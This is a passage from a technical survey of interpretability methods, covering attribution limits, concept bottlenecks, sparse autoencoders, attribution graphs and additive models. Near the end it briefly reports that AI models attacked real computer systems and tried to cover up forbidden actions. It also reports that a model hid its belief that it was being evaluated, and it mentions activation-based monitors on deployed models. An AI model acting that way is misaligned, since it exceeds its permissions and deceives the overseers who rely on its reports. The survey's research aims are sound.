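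Contributions that add up exactly to the output can still mislead when features interact, as with the yellow breast and thin beak that count only together. Suppose the output is the product of two concepts, f = c₁ · c₂, and both are 1, with a baseline of 0 for each. Switching on c₁ first changes nothing, and switching on c₂ then adds 1. In the opposite order, c₁ adds the 1. SHAP averages over the two orders and gives each concept ½. These contributions add up to the output, but removing either concept lowers the output by 1, twice the contribution it was given.

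Two other models get the same explanation:

| Model | Output at (1, 1) | SHAP contributions | Output after removing one concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both concepts needed: c₁ · c₂ | 1 | ½ and ½ | 0 |
| Average: (c₁ + c₂) / 2 | 1 | ½ and ½ | ½ |
| Either concept enough: c₁ + c₂ − c₁ · c₂ | 1 | ½ and ½ | 1 |

With LIME, the fitted sum depends on how much weight the less similar copies get. If all four combinations of present and absent concepts get equal weight, the best sum for the product is −¼ + ½c₁ + ½c₂, which gives ¾ at (1, 1) instead of 1. If the copy without either concept gets almost no weight, the best sum is close to −1 + c₁ + c₂. This correctly predicts the output when one concept is removed, but when both are removed it predicts about −1 instead of 0.

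### Why complete attributions can't settle what a change would do

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem affects every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its contributions add up to the model's output minus the model's average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's contribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature along the way.

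Someone who sees only the contributions may want to know how the model behaves near a given input, such as whether a higher credit score would help a person whose loan application failed. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for reasonably flexible models such as neural networks, no rule based on the contributions alone can guarantee a better answer than random guessing.

An input's contribution may not show whether increasing that input would raise or lower the output. Suppose a model has a single input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1, and its output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual value. A complete method has to give the input a contribution of 1. But the output may rise steadily from 0 to 1 and keep rising, so that a larger input would raise it, or it may rise to 2 halfway and still be falling when it reaches 1, so that a larger input would lower it. The contribution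 is 1 in both cases because it depends on the difference in output between the baseline and the actual input, not on how the output changes near the actual input.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial analysis that treated eligibility rules with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on the survival measure. The theorem shows that a value near zero doesn't justify this conclusion. The theorem describes the worst case, but they also found failures on average across eight standard tabular and image datasets. For very small changes, they consider the gradient, the slope of the output at the input, more reliable. For larger changes, they recommend repeatedly altering the feature and rerunning the model, which takes more computation but measures the effect directly.

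The theorem doesn't apply to a model that is itself a weighted sum, and for such a model most attribution methods find the correct weights. The last layer of an ordinary classifier is a weighted sum, so an analyst can avoid the problem by explaining that layer instead of the whole network.

### Rewriting the last layer with named directions

Zhou, Sun and colleagues took this approach in 2018 with interpretable basis decomposition, which splits a label's weights w into a mixture of concept directions and a remainder r. The method adds concepts one at a time, each time picking the one that leaves the shortest remainder. Computing a concept's contribution for each region of the photograph produces a heat map showing where the evidence for it is.

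A short remainder can still make a large contribution. Suppose w = (10, 1) and the only concept direction covers the first number. The remainder, r = (0, 1), then makes up 1% of the squared length of w. For a photograph with activations (5, 1), the concept contributes 50 and the remainder 1. For one with activations (1, 8), the concept contributes 10 and the remainder 8, which is 44% of the total. An analyst therefore has to report the remainder for each photograph as well as for the weights.

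Overlapping concepts also make the weights ambiguous. If the directions for "yellow" and "yellow breast" are almost the same, weights of 3 and −1 give nearly the same logit and remainder as weights of 1 and 1, but the negative weight makes one of the concepts seem to count against the warbler.

A post-hoc concept bottleneck turns the directions into scores first. If v_i is the direction for concept i and h is the list of activations, the concept's score is

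c_i = (v_i · h) / ‖v_i‖²

The strict form drops the hybrid bottleneck's unnamed term, so a new final layer predicts the labels from the concept scores alone. This layer is usually trained on the correct labels rather than on the original network's outputs, so it is a separate classifier on the same backbone. To explain the original network, an analyst has to fit the layer to that network's logits and report the error of the fit.

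SpLiCE, which Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues published in 2024, applies the idea to CLIP's lists of numbers, or embeddings, which place pictures and phrases in a shared space. The vocabulary consists of thousands of common words and short phrases. For each picture, with embedding z, the program looks for non-negative weights that minimise

‖z − (w₁t₁ + … + w_m t_m)‖² + λ(w₁ + … + w_m)

where t_i is the embedding of word i and λ keeps most of the weights at zero. CLIP places pictures and text in somewhat separate regions of the space, so the program first subtracts the average of each. It doesn't need to train a network or collect any labelled examples.

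The result is a short list of weighted words, so the score of a linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings can be written as a sum over those words plus a remainder. If the classifier's weights for "warbler" are u, word i, with weight w_i and vector t_i, contributes w_i(u · t_i). The remainder comes from the part of the embedding that the words don't reproduce. The vocabulary supplies the names, so nobody has to work out afterwards what a direction means. But a word can appear in the list because CLIP associates it with the scene, even if the thing it names isn't in the picture.

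### Testing whether the fitted concepts match their names

The synthetic drawings of Schmalwasser and colleagues show how much depends on where the concepts come from. The backbone had learned from drawings with several objects, and the new task had 36 kinds of single object. The last column gives the accuracy after the correct rule from concepts to objects replaced the trained final layer:

| Source of the concepts | Concept judgements correct | Accuracy, trained final layer | Accuracy, correct rule |
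|---|---|---|---|
| Single-object drawings | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

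The row with random errors shows how well training can average them out. Schmalwasser and colleagues derive the reason from the training objective. Labelling errors distort a concept only if they correlate with particular activations, and random errors don't.

The share of correct concept judgements can be misleading. With labels from the object detector Grounding DINO, 85% of the judgements were right, yet the correct rule identified only 4% of the objects. The detector rarely recognised these concepts. Each object has only a few of them, so a concept layer that nearly always outputs "absent" will be right most of the time but miss the information the rule needs. In the second row, only 70% of the judgements were right, but the learned directions were almost identical to the true ones, and the correct rule still worked.

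One of the two warning signs that Schmalwasser and colleagues propose applies when the concepts come from a different image collection. A small classifier is trained to tell the two collections apart from their activations. The better it separates them, the less the concepts should carry over. In their tests, this measure had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual errors. It requires no concept labels for the new task.

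The other sign, the correlation between labelling errors and activations, seems less useful on its own. Grounding DINO is the best of the three labellers by this criterion, with an average correlation of 0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. But the bottleneck that used Grounding DINO did by far the worst with the correct rule. Calculating the correlation also requires true concept labels, which analysts rarely have.

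On the ordinary photographs of CIFAR-100, bottlenecks with named concepts were only marginally more accurate than bottlenecks with the same number of random directions.

### Splitting a language model's logit by layer

Language models offer a sum of a different kind. Such a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and gives every token in its vocabulary a logit. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The final total is

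x = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a_L + m_L

where e represents the current token. Each a is the output of an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and each m is the output of a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of ordinary neurons that processes it. The logit of token t is

logit_t = u_t · x / s(x)

where u_t is a list of learned weights for that token and s(x) measures the overall size of x. Multiplying u_t by each part of x separately and dividing by s(x) splits the logit into one contribution per layer. Researchers call this direct logit attribution.

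A normalisation layer divides by s(x) to keep the numbers in a standard range. On a given text, s(x) is a known number and the contributions add up exactly. But s(x) depends on every part of x, so the contributions only approximate the effect of removing a layer.

Suppose x is the sum of two parts, (6, 0) and (0, 8), and the normalisation divides by the length of x, which is 10. If u_t = (10, 0), the logit is 10 × 6 / 10 = 6. The first part contributes all of it and the second contributes nothing. But removing the second part reduces the length of x from 10 to 6, which raises the logit by 4, to 10.

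Direct logit attribution also misses indirect effects. An early layer may add almost nothing directly to the logit but supply information that a later layer turns into a large contribution. Each term in the sum is also a whole layer, which does many unrelated things and so can't be described by a single name.

### Learning a dictionary of directions

To get parts that people can name, researchers break the activations down further with a sparse autoencoder, the tool that *AnyBottle* uses to find its directions. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept across many of them. The autoencoder tries to undo this by writing the activations x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

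x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b

An encoder computes the strengths z from x, and a decoder stores the directions d. Both learn by minimising

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + … + z_m)

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second keeps most strengths at zero. Some versions instead set a limit on how many directions can be active. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 73,728 directions for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google with 2,304 activations per token at each layer. They tried versions in which between 80 and 320 directions were active at a time.

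Naming the directions is the last step. A program collects the texts that activate a direction most strongly, and a language model writes a short description, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities". Another language model then uses the description to predict which of 100 new texts activate the direction, when half of them do. The direction's interpretability score is the share of texts this model classifies correctly.

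If the autoencoder reads the final residual stream, its dictionary provides a named sum for the logit:

logit_t = Σ_j z_j(u_t · d_j)/s + (u_t · b)/s + (u_t · error)/s

Here s is s(x) from before, and the error, x − x̂, is the part of x that the dictionary does not reproduce. This error plays the same role as the remainder in the bird example.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

An analyst can also test a dictionary by running the language model with the dictionary's reconstruction in place of the real activations. The first results were poor. Bushnaq estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at one layer made a model's predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation.

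Many papers at the time made the damage look small by reporting it as a change in loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Bushnaq points out that the same increase in loss is more serious when the loss starts lower. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes far more training than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because models improve quickly at first and then need more and more computation for each further gain. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda agreed but warned that the estimate is rough, because it is difficult to convert a loss into an amount of computation.

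Later figures come from different models and measures, so they can't be read as a trend. In 2025, *Circuit Tracing*, from the AI company Anthropic, reported reconstruction errors, averaged over all layers, of about 11.5% for an 18-layer research model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The dictionaries had 10 million directions for the research model and 30 million for Haiku. Both sets of directions came from transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict the output of an MLP layer from its input, so they replace a step of the computation instead of rewriting its result. In 2026, the autoencoders of Korznikov and colleagues explained up to about 85% of the variance in one layer of Gemma 2 2B with 160 directions active, leaving at least about 15% unexplained.

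Errors grow when an analyst replaces many layers at once, because each layer then receives the errors of those before it. *Circuit Tracing* replaced every MLP layer of an 18-layer model with transcoders, and the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's only half the time. The test used text on which the original was right but less than 80% confident, so the match would probably be higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens.

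To explain the original model rather than this weaker copy, they record the transcoders' error at every layer and token of a given text and add it back as an error node. They also freeze, at their values on that text, the amounts by which the normalisation layers divide and the attention patterns, which determine where each token takes information from. Every activation and logit then matches the original exactly. Each logit, and the input to each direction, is a sum of contributions from earlier directions, tokens and error nodes.

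The resulting attribution graph shows how information flows from the text to the answer. When the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the three main paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", pass through directions that promote the first letter of each word, and end at the logit for "DAG". "National" has little influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects the attention patterns, which the method freezes and so can't explain.

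Error nodes have no inputs, so an analyst who reaches one can't trace the computation any further. In one graph that the researchers offer as representative, 80% of the input to its nodes, weighted by importance, came from named directions or tokens. But only 61% of the influence on the answer could be traced all the way back to the text, because small gaps at each step add up over a long path. The other 39% began in error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, in place of directions that can write to several layers, the 80% figure fell only to 78%, but the 61% figure fell to 37%.

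People can't read the full graphs, which may have millions of connections, so a program removes the less important nodes. In another acronym example, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87 on completeness, the first of these measures. Cutting it to 55 nodes lowered the score to 0.70, and cutting it to 27 lowered it to 0.58. Removing nodes makes the explanation cover less of the computation but doesn't change the answer, which the original model produces.

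Matching the original on one text doesn't guarantee that the graph describes the same mechanism. The researchers suspect that freezing the normalisation is one reason the graph's estimates of the size of an effect can be badly wrong several layers after a change, even when the direction is roughly right.

### Dictionaries that differ and dictionaries that are partly random

One objection to sparse autoencoders is that training twice gives two different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same model and data, but from different random starting points, learned different sets of directions. In one comparison on Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the directions were shared. The same prediction then has two different lists of contributions. Rudin's Rashomon set contains many accurate models, each with its own formula, whereas both lists here describe a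 single model that the analyst is trying to understand.

A supporter could reply that both lists may be right. One dictionary might have a direction for birds where another has separate ones for warblers and ducks. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether dictionaries contain the true parts at all, using artificial activations whose true parts they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each example by adding up about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then gave four kinds of autoencoder the correct number of directions and the correct number to use per example.

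When all directions were equally common, three of the four kinds explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true directions; one found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth, TopK, which allows the same number of active directions in every example, found 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where some directions were thousands of times more common than others, all four kinds explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the true directions and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

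So different levels of detail don't fully explain why dictionaries differ, since a dictionary can reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong directions. Korznikov and colleagues note that mathematicians had long known this could happen, because many different sets of directions can fit the same data. TopK's success in the simpler test shows that the training method matters a great deal. Concepts in real networks also tend to occur together, which would probably make the task harder than it is in these artificial examples.

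The true directions in Gemma 2 2B are unknown, so the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with three versions that they had partly prevented from learning. In the first, the dictionary's directions stayed at their random starting values. In the second, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. In the third, the encoder's weights were random, which largely fixed in advance which texts would activate each direction.

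The version with limited movement did about as well as the ordinary autoencoder. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85%, and its interpretability score was 0.87 to 0.88, compared with 0.90. On a test of whether one direction could identify a concept such as the sentiment of a review, it scored 0.69, compared with 0.72. On a test of editing one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language, it scored 0.73, compared with 0.72.

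But this version is less random than it sounds, because the autoencoder can learn a lot about a useful direction while staying "near" its random start. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction r is almost at right angles to any useful direction t. The mixture 0.8r + 0.6t therefore has a cosine of about 0.8 with r, which is within the limit, and about 0.6 with t.

The versions with completely frozen parts are a stricter comparison, and most of their results were clearly worse. They explained only 58% and 60% of the variance. With random directions, the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, and with a random encoder, only about 30% of the directions had an interpretability score above 0.7. The exception was the test of identifying a concept from one direction, where random directions and ordinary training both scored 0.70 in one setting. With tens of thousands of directions to choose from,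 some will fit almost any concept by chance, so that test is poor evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own concepts. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of sparse autoencoders themselves. They recommend that anyone proposing a new kind show that it clearly beats these partly random versions.

### Plausible explanations of untrained networks

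*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) raises a broader objection. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They used a standard analysis that tested many brain regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some regions seemed, by chance, to respond to the people's emotions.

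The paper repeats the exercise with BERT, an older language model, after replacing all its learned weights with random ones. It takes the activations for 300 sentences from film reviews and looks for patterns that correlate with positive or negative reviews. Several correlations appear significant, and a simple probe predicts the sentiment better than chance. The random network has learned nothing about reviews, but different words still produce different activations, and a probe can use those differences. The paper also cites studies in which saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and circuit analyses gave plausible results for random networks.

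Its remedy is to run the same analysis on the trained network and on copies with random weights, and to count a finding only if it is clearly stronger in the trained one. For probes, this removed some false findings and made the remaining effects much smaller. An analyst can easily make such copies of a network, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. The comparison can also be narrower, for example by randomizing the weights of a single block of layers to test whether the pattern depends on that block.

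The paper calls this test a low bar, because an explanation can pass it without being the only one that fits. A probe or a dictionary can often fit the same activations in several ways, which analysts can address by restricting the kinds of explanation they use. Experiments that switch parts off can miss parts the network uses, because networks often have several pathways that are each enough to produce an answer, and switching one off may change nothing. Finding these parts takes more specific experiments. The paper accepts that there may be no single true explanation, and proposes judging each one by how well it predicts the network's behaviour on a stated set of questions, with an estimate of the uncertainty.

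### Reading the neurons directly, or giving up the sum

Some researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, now doubt that a fitted dictionary is necessary. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that most of a network's neurons make sense individually. A preliminary study of the language model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's strong positive and strong negative responses separately. About 90% of these responses had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In Cammarata's account, many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things developed from one idea. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself".

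If this is right, the sum needs no dictionary and has no reconstruction error, because the neurons are the network's actual parts. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), concludes that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. The blogger testingthewaters (2026) reports in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that, in that paper, setting the weakest 92% of neuron activations to zero raised a model's loss by only 2.9%. Even a small rise in loss can undo a good deal of training, as Bushnaq argues, so this figure alone doesn't show that the weak activations are unimportant. Cammarata presents the idea as a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

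Anthropic still uses fitted dictionaries but has run into practical limits. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results from June, calls sparse autoencoders valuable for studying safety-relevant behaviour, such as a model's awareness that it is being tested. But even a short conversation can activate thousands to millions of directions, many of which concern only grammar or particular words.

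One experiment in the collection averages the activations over a whole conversation turn before fitting the dictionary. In one example, a model gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary dictionary's strongest directions concerned digits and arithmetic, while the dictionary fitted to averages had a direction for wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge chose the averaged directions as the better description of a turn 77% of the time. They were worse for picking out a particular turn from a set of ten, at 74% compared with 95% for the ordinary ones, because averaging loses details.

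Other work replaces the sum with a written description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation in ordinary text and another to rebuild the activation from that text. They train the two together to make the rebuilt activation as accurate as possible. In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Text can express far more than a list of names, but it doesn't show how much each statement contributes to a logit. Training also doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so researchers have to confirm them by other methods.

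These developments are part of a wider change of priorities. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with direct practical use. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic. The team there had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

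Lindsey gives several reasons. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to each incident. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activations into text is working better. Some of the monitors on Anthropic's deployed models are already based on such tools, although the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

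## How much accuracy is lost, and to what?

Fitting a weighted sum to a trained network does not change the network's accuracy, but a model that predicts from named concepts usually loses some accuracy. The losses described so far range from 0.4 percentage points for the bottlenecks in *AnyBottle* to 24 points for a model with only nine concepts for 50 kinds of animal. Accuracy may fall because a weighted sum is too simple to use all the information in the concepts, or because the concepts leave out information in the input.

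### Splitting the loss in two

Let E_sum be the lowest error that any additive function of the concepts can reach. Let E_any be the lowest error that any function of the concepts can reach, however complicated, and let E_input be the lowest error that any function of the full input can reach. Then

accuracy cost = (E_sum − E_any) + (E_any − E_input)

The first bracket is the accuracy lost by restricting the model to a weighted sum, and the second is the accuracy lost by using a limited vocabulary of concepts. Suppose a weighted sum of bird concepts misclassifies 16 photographs in 100, a deep network trained on the same concept scores misclassifies 13, and an unconstrained network misclassifies 12. The weighted sum then accounts for three points of lost accuracy and the limited vocabulary for one. Interaction terms could recover up to three points, but only more concepts or better concept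 scores could recover the remaining point.

If a model computes its concept scores from the input, limiting it to those scores can't improve accuracy, and neither can requiring it to combine them additively. Every additive function of the scores is also a function of the scores, and every function of the scores is also a function of the input. This reasoning doesn't apply to concept values that people supply, which may contain information that is hard to see in the photograph. With correct values for all 112 bird concepts, the linear layer of Marcou and colleagues identified every bird, while their unconstrained network was right 68.6% of the time. The accuracy lost by limiting a model to named concepts therefore comes from badly detected concepts as well as missing ones.

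Trained models only approximate the best possible functions, so restricting a model can improve its measured accuracy. On the knee X-rays used by Koh and colleagues, for example, limiting the model to ten named concepts made it slightly more accurate. Combining those concepts in a weighted sum lost almost no accuracy compared with feeding them to a small network.

### Measuring what a sum leaves out

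Statisticians measure the price of adding with a method called functional analysis of variance, or functional ANOVA. It splits any function of several inputs into separate effects and interactions. Cheon, Joo and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov–Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions*, write it as

F(x) = f₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_jk(x_j, x_k) + ρ(x)

Here f₀ is the average output. The term f_j is how much the average output changes once we know input j, and f_jk is what knowing inputs j and k together adds to their separate effects. The last term, ρ, contains all interactions among three or more inputs.

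If the inputs vary independently, the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of F. Suppose the inputs are concepts and F is the best prediction that can be made from them, which under squared error is the average outcome for each combination of concepts. The best additive prediction is then f₀ plus the single-concept terms, and its expected squared error exceeds that of F by exactly the total variance of the terms that involve two or more concepts.

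Debot and Marra use a standard example of a function that no weighted sum can represent. The exclusive or, or XOR, of two concepts is 1 when exactly one of them is present. Suppose all four combinations are equally likely, and a linear rule answers 1 whenever c₁ + c₂ − 0.5 is above zero:

| c₁ | c₂ | XOR | c₁ + c₂ − 0.5 | Rule's answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | Yes |
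| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | No |

The rule gets three of the four cases right, and no other weights do better. With weights w₁ and w₂ and a bias b, a perfect rule would need w₁ + b and w₂ + b to be above zero, so their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, would also be above zero. But it would also need b and w₁ + w₂ + b to be zero or less, which is impossible because they have the same sum.

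Functional ANOVA gives an even starker result. The average output is ½, and it is still ½ when we know that the first concept is present, or that it is absent. The same is true of the second concept. Both single-concept terms are therefore zero and explain none of the variance. The interaction term, which is always +½ or −½, explains all of it. Adding one product to the sum makes the prediction perfect:

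XOR = c₁ + c₂ − 2c₁c₂

This formula includes c₁ and c₂ as separate terms even though their ANOVA terms are zero. The product c₁c₂ is larger on average when either concept is present, and the separate terms cancel that effect.

Most interactions are less damaging. If the output is 1 only when both concepts are present, the single-concept terms explain only two thirds of the variance, but a linear rule that predicts 1 when c₁ + c₂ is above 1.5 is always right. The loss also depends on which combinations occur in the data. For example, if two concepts never appear together, c₁ + c₂ equals their XOR exactly.

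### Why adding can cost little in recognising species

Many classifiers choose the label with the highest logit, and for them a weighted sum can do more than XOR suggests. Suppose each label has a fixed list of concepts that are present, and all others are absent. Let the logit of a label be

2 × (concepts on its list that the photograph shows) − (length of its list)

This is a weighted sum with a bias, and the label whose list best matches the photograph gets the highest logit. Suppose the warbler's list is "yellow breast" and "thin beak", and the wagtail's also includes "long tail". If a photograph shows all three concepts, the warbler's logit is 4 − 2 = 2 and the wagtail's is 6 − 3 = 3. If the photograph shows no long tail but still shows the other two, the warbler's logit is still 2 and the wagtail's is 4 − 3 = 1.

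If no two labels have the same list of concepts and the concept scores are correct, this sum always gives the right label. This fits the perfect results that Marcou and colleagues got from a linear layer with correct values for the full lists. For tasks like these, most of the lost accuracy comes from the concept vocabulary.

Adding becomes expensive when one label covers several quite different combinations. A bird species whose males and females look different could be an example.

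### Adding groups instead of single features

For photographs and text, some researchers let each term of the sum depend on a group of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) first proves that single-feature contributions can't describe some simple functions. It defines the insertion error by blanking out all the features, restoring a subset, and taking the difference between the resulting change in the correct output and the sum of the restored features' contributions.

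Suppose the correct output is the product of two features, both equal to 1, and their contributions are a₁ and a₂. Restoring either feature alone changes nothing, while restoring both raises the output by 1. The total insertion error is

|a₁| + |a₂| + |1 − a₁ − a₂|

which is at least 1 whatever the contributions are. If the two features instead form one group, which counts only when both are present, a contribution of 1 reduces the error to zero. You and colleagues prove that, in general, m groups are enough for any polynomial with m terms.

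They also calculate a lower bound on the error for sums of two overlapping products and find that it grows exponentially with the number of features. The bound applies to the total error over every subset of features, and each extra feature doubles the number of subsets, so the average error per subset can still be small. With 30 features, giving every feature a contribution of zero produces a total error of only 2,048 over about a billion subsets. The theorem shows that single-feature contributions can't be exact, but it concerns how well they predict the effect of restoring features, not how often the model predicts the right label.

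Sum-of-Parts adapts an existing network so that its output is a weighted sum of predictions, each made from one group of image patches or words. One trained module selects up to 20 groups, each covering 20% of the input. The original network, left unchanged, makes a prediction from each group with the rest of the input hidden. A second trained module gives each prediction a weight, often zero.

Sum-of-Parts mislabelled 26.7% of ImageNet-S photographs, while the original network mislabelled 9.7%. BagNet, an earlier network that adds up evidence from fixed patches, mislabelled 50.1%. Sum-of-Parts lost less accuracy on a reading comprehension task, where the error rose from 31.8% to 36.6%. On maps of matter in the universe, the squared error rose from 0.009 to 0.025. Five groups worked almost as well as 20 on photographs, so a shortage of groups probably doesn't explain the 17-point loss there.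 The hidden patches may explain part of it, since the original network has to classify photographs with four fifths of the content missing.

Grouping recovers accuracy by letting each term in the sum include interactions among the features in its group. A reader can see which part of a beagle photograph contributed most, but a full neural network still computed that contribution, and the group has no name. You et al. tested whether the groups' shapes alone reveal the label, and found that a network shown only the shapes guessed no better than chance.

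### Additive models on tables

Tabular data is good for measuring how much accuracy a model loses by being additive. The columns serve as the named concepts, and additive models and their competitors use the same columns, so any difference in accuracy comes from the form of the model or from how well its training works.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept the 51 that represented realistic prediction tasks. It tested 16 kinds of model, trying up to 200 random settings for most of them. Its main measure is the Elo rating used in chess. A model rated 400 points above another is expected to beat it on 91% of datasets, and a random forest with standard settings has a rating of 1,000. A second measure, improvability, is the average percentage by which the best method's error on each dataset is lower than the model's.

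These are some of the results. The last two columns are for models that combine several tuned versions:

| Model | Type | Elo, standard settings | Elo, tuned and combined | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | Neural network | 1,246 | 1,569 | 6.4% |
| TabM | Neural network | 1,348 | 1,552 | 6.7% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,206 | 1,532 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1,432 | 1,489 | 7.6% |
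| TorchMLP | Simple neural network | 1,067 | 1,334 | 10.3% |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | Additive, with pairs | 1,202 | 1,292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest | Many trees | 1,000 | 1,201 | 14.9% |
| Linear model | Additive, straight lines | 856 | 919 | 30.6% |

Based on Elo ratings, we expect LightGBM to beat the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) on about 80% of datasets after tuning. But Elo ignores the size of each win, and the improvability figures suggest that the difference in error is modest. CatBoost's typical error is very roughly 7% lower than the EBM's. On a task where the EBM has an AUC of 0.85, CatBoost's would be about 0.86.

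Some of this difference has causes other than the additive form. A random forest can represent any interaction, yet it rates below the EBM, so the quality of the training method matters too. Tuning also has a large effect. With standard settings, the EBM beats the simple neural network by 135 points, but after tuning it trails by 42.

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers that compared the two kinds of model on a total of 430 datasets and found no consistent winner. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and those with more columns, though their advantage shrank over time. Papers about applications probably tune their networks less thoroughly than benchmarks do, which may explain why the review's conclusion is more favourable to additive models.

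The best unconstrained models have improved since then. In the TabArena ratings as of June 2026, reproduced in Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, the EBM had 1,272 points, LightGBM 1,433 and the leading single model, TabPFN-3, 1,673. The EBM's gap to the best single model had grown from 277 points to 401. TabPFN-3 is a network that its developers trained before applying it to any of these datasets, so part of its lead comes from earlier training that the EBM lacks, and not from the freedom to use interactions.

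### With and without pairwise terms

TabArena doesn't show how much of the EBM's accuracy comes from pairwise terms, because every tuned version includes them. Other studies suggest that these terms improve accuracy on some tables but also make the model harder to read. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) points out that a pair's contribution belongs to two features jointly, so the prediction no longer has one contribution per feature. In a model of bicycle rentals, a reader has to combine one curve with seven heat maps to see the effect of the hour.

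That paper's alternative, CALM, gives a feature several curves and uses other features to choose between them. Rentals peak at commuting times on working days and around midday on days off, so the hour gets one curve for each kind of day. This also solves XOR, because c₁ can raise the output when c₂ is absent and lower it when c₂ is present. On the rental data, CALM closed 83% of the accuracy gap between a purely additive model and one with pairwise terms. Across 24 datasets, it never did worse than the purely additive model and matched or beat the EBM with pairwise terms on more than half. It needed only about eight extra curves.

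*BAM* (Koike, 2026) keeps the pairs but limits each one to a single smooth bump, which can be lopsided. In ordinary models, a pair's heat map can be too irregular for an expert to check against what is known about the subject. On six tables, its model was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as models with unrestricted pairs.

A few well-chosen interactions can be enough to match the accuracy of boosted trees. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses a large pre-trained model to find the interactions that matter. An EBM with four of these interactions ranked above XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, on regression tasks from the PMLB collection. But Erickson and colleagues found that 180 PMLB datasets were generated from two families of mathematical formulas. If the comparison includes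 many of these, it may favour the EBM, which would only have to find the few interactions in each formula.

Cheon and colleagues allow interactions of any order and then measure them. Their model, MJBoost, adds up many units of the form g(φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂) + …), in which every function is a curve. Applying a curve to a sum creates interactions, as in

x₁x₂ = ¼[(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²]

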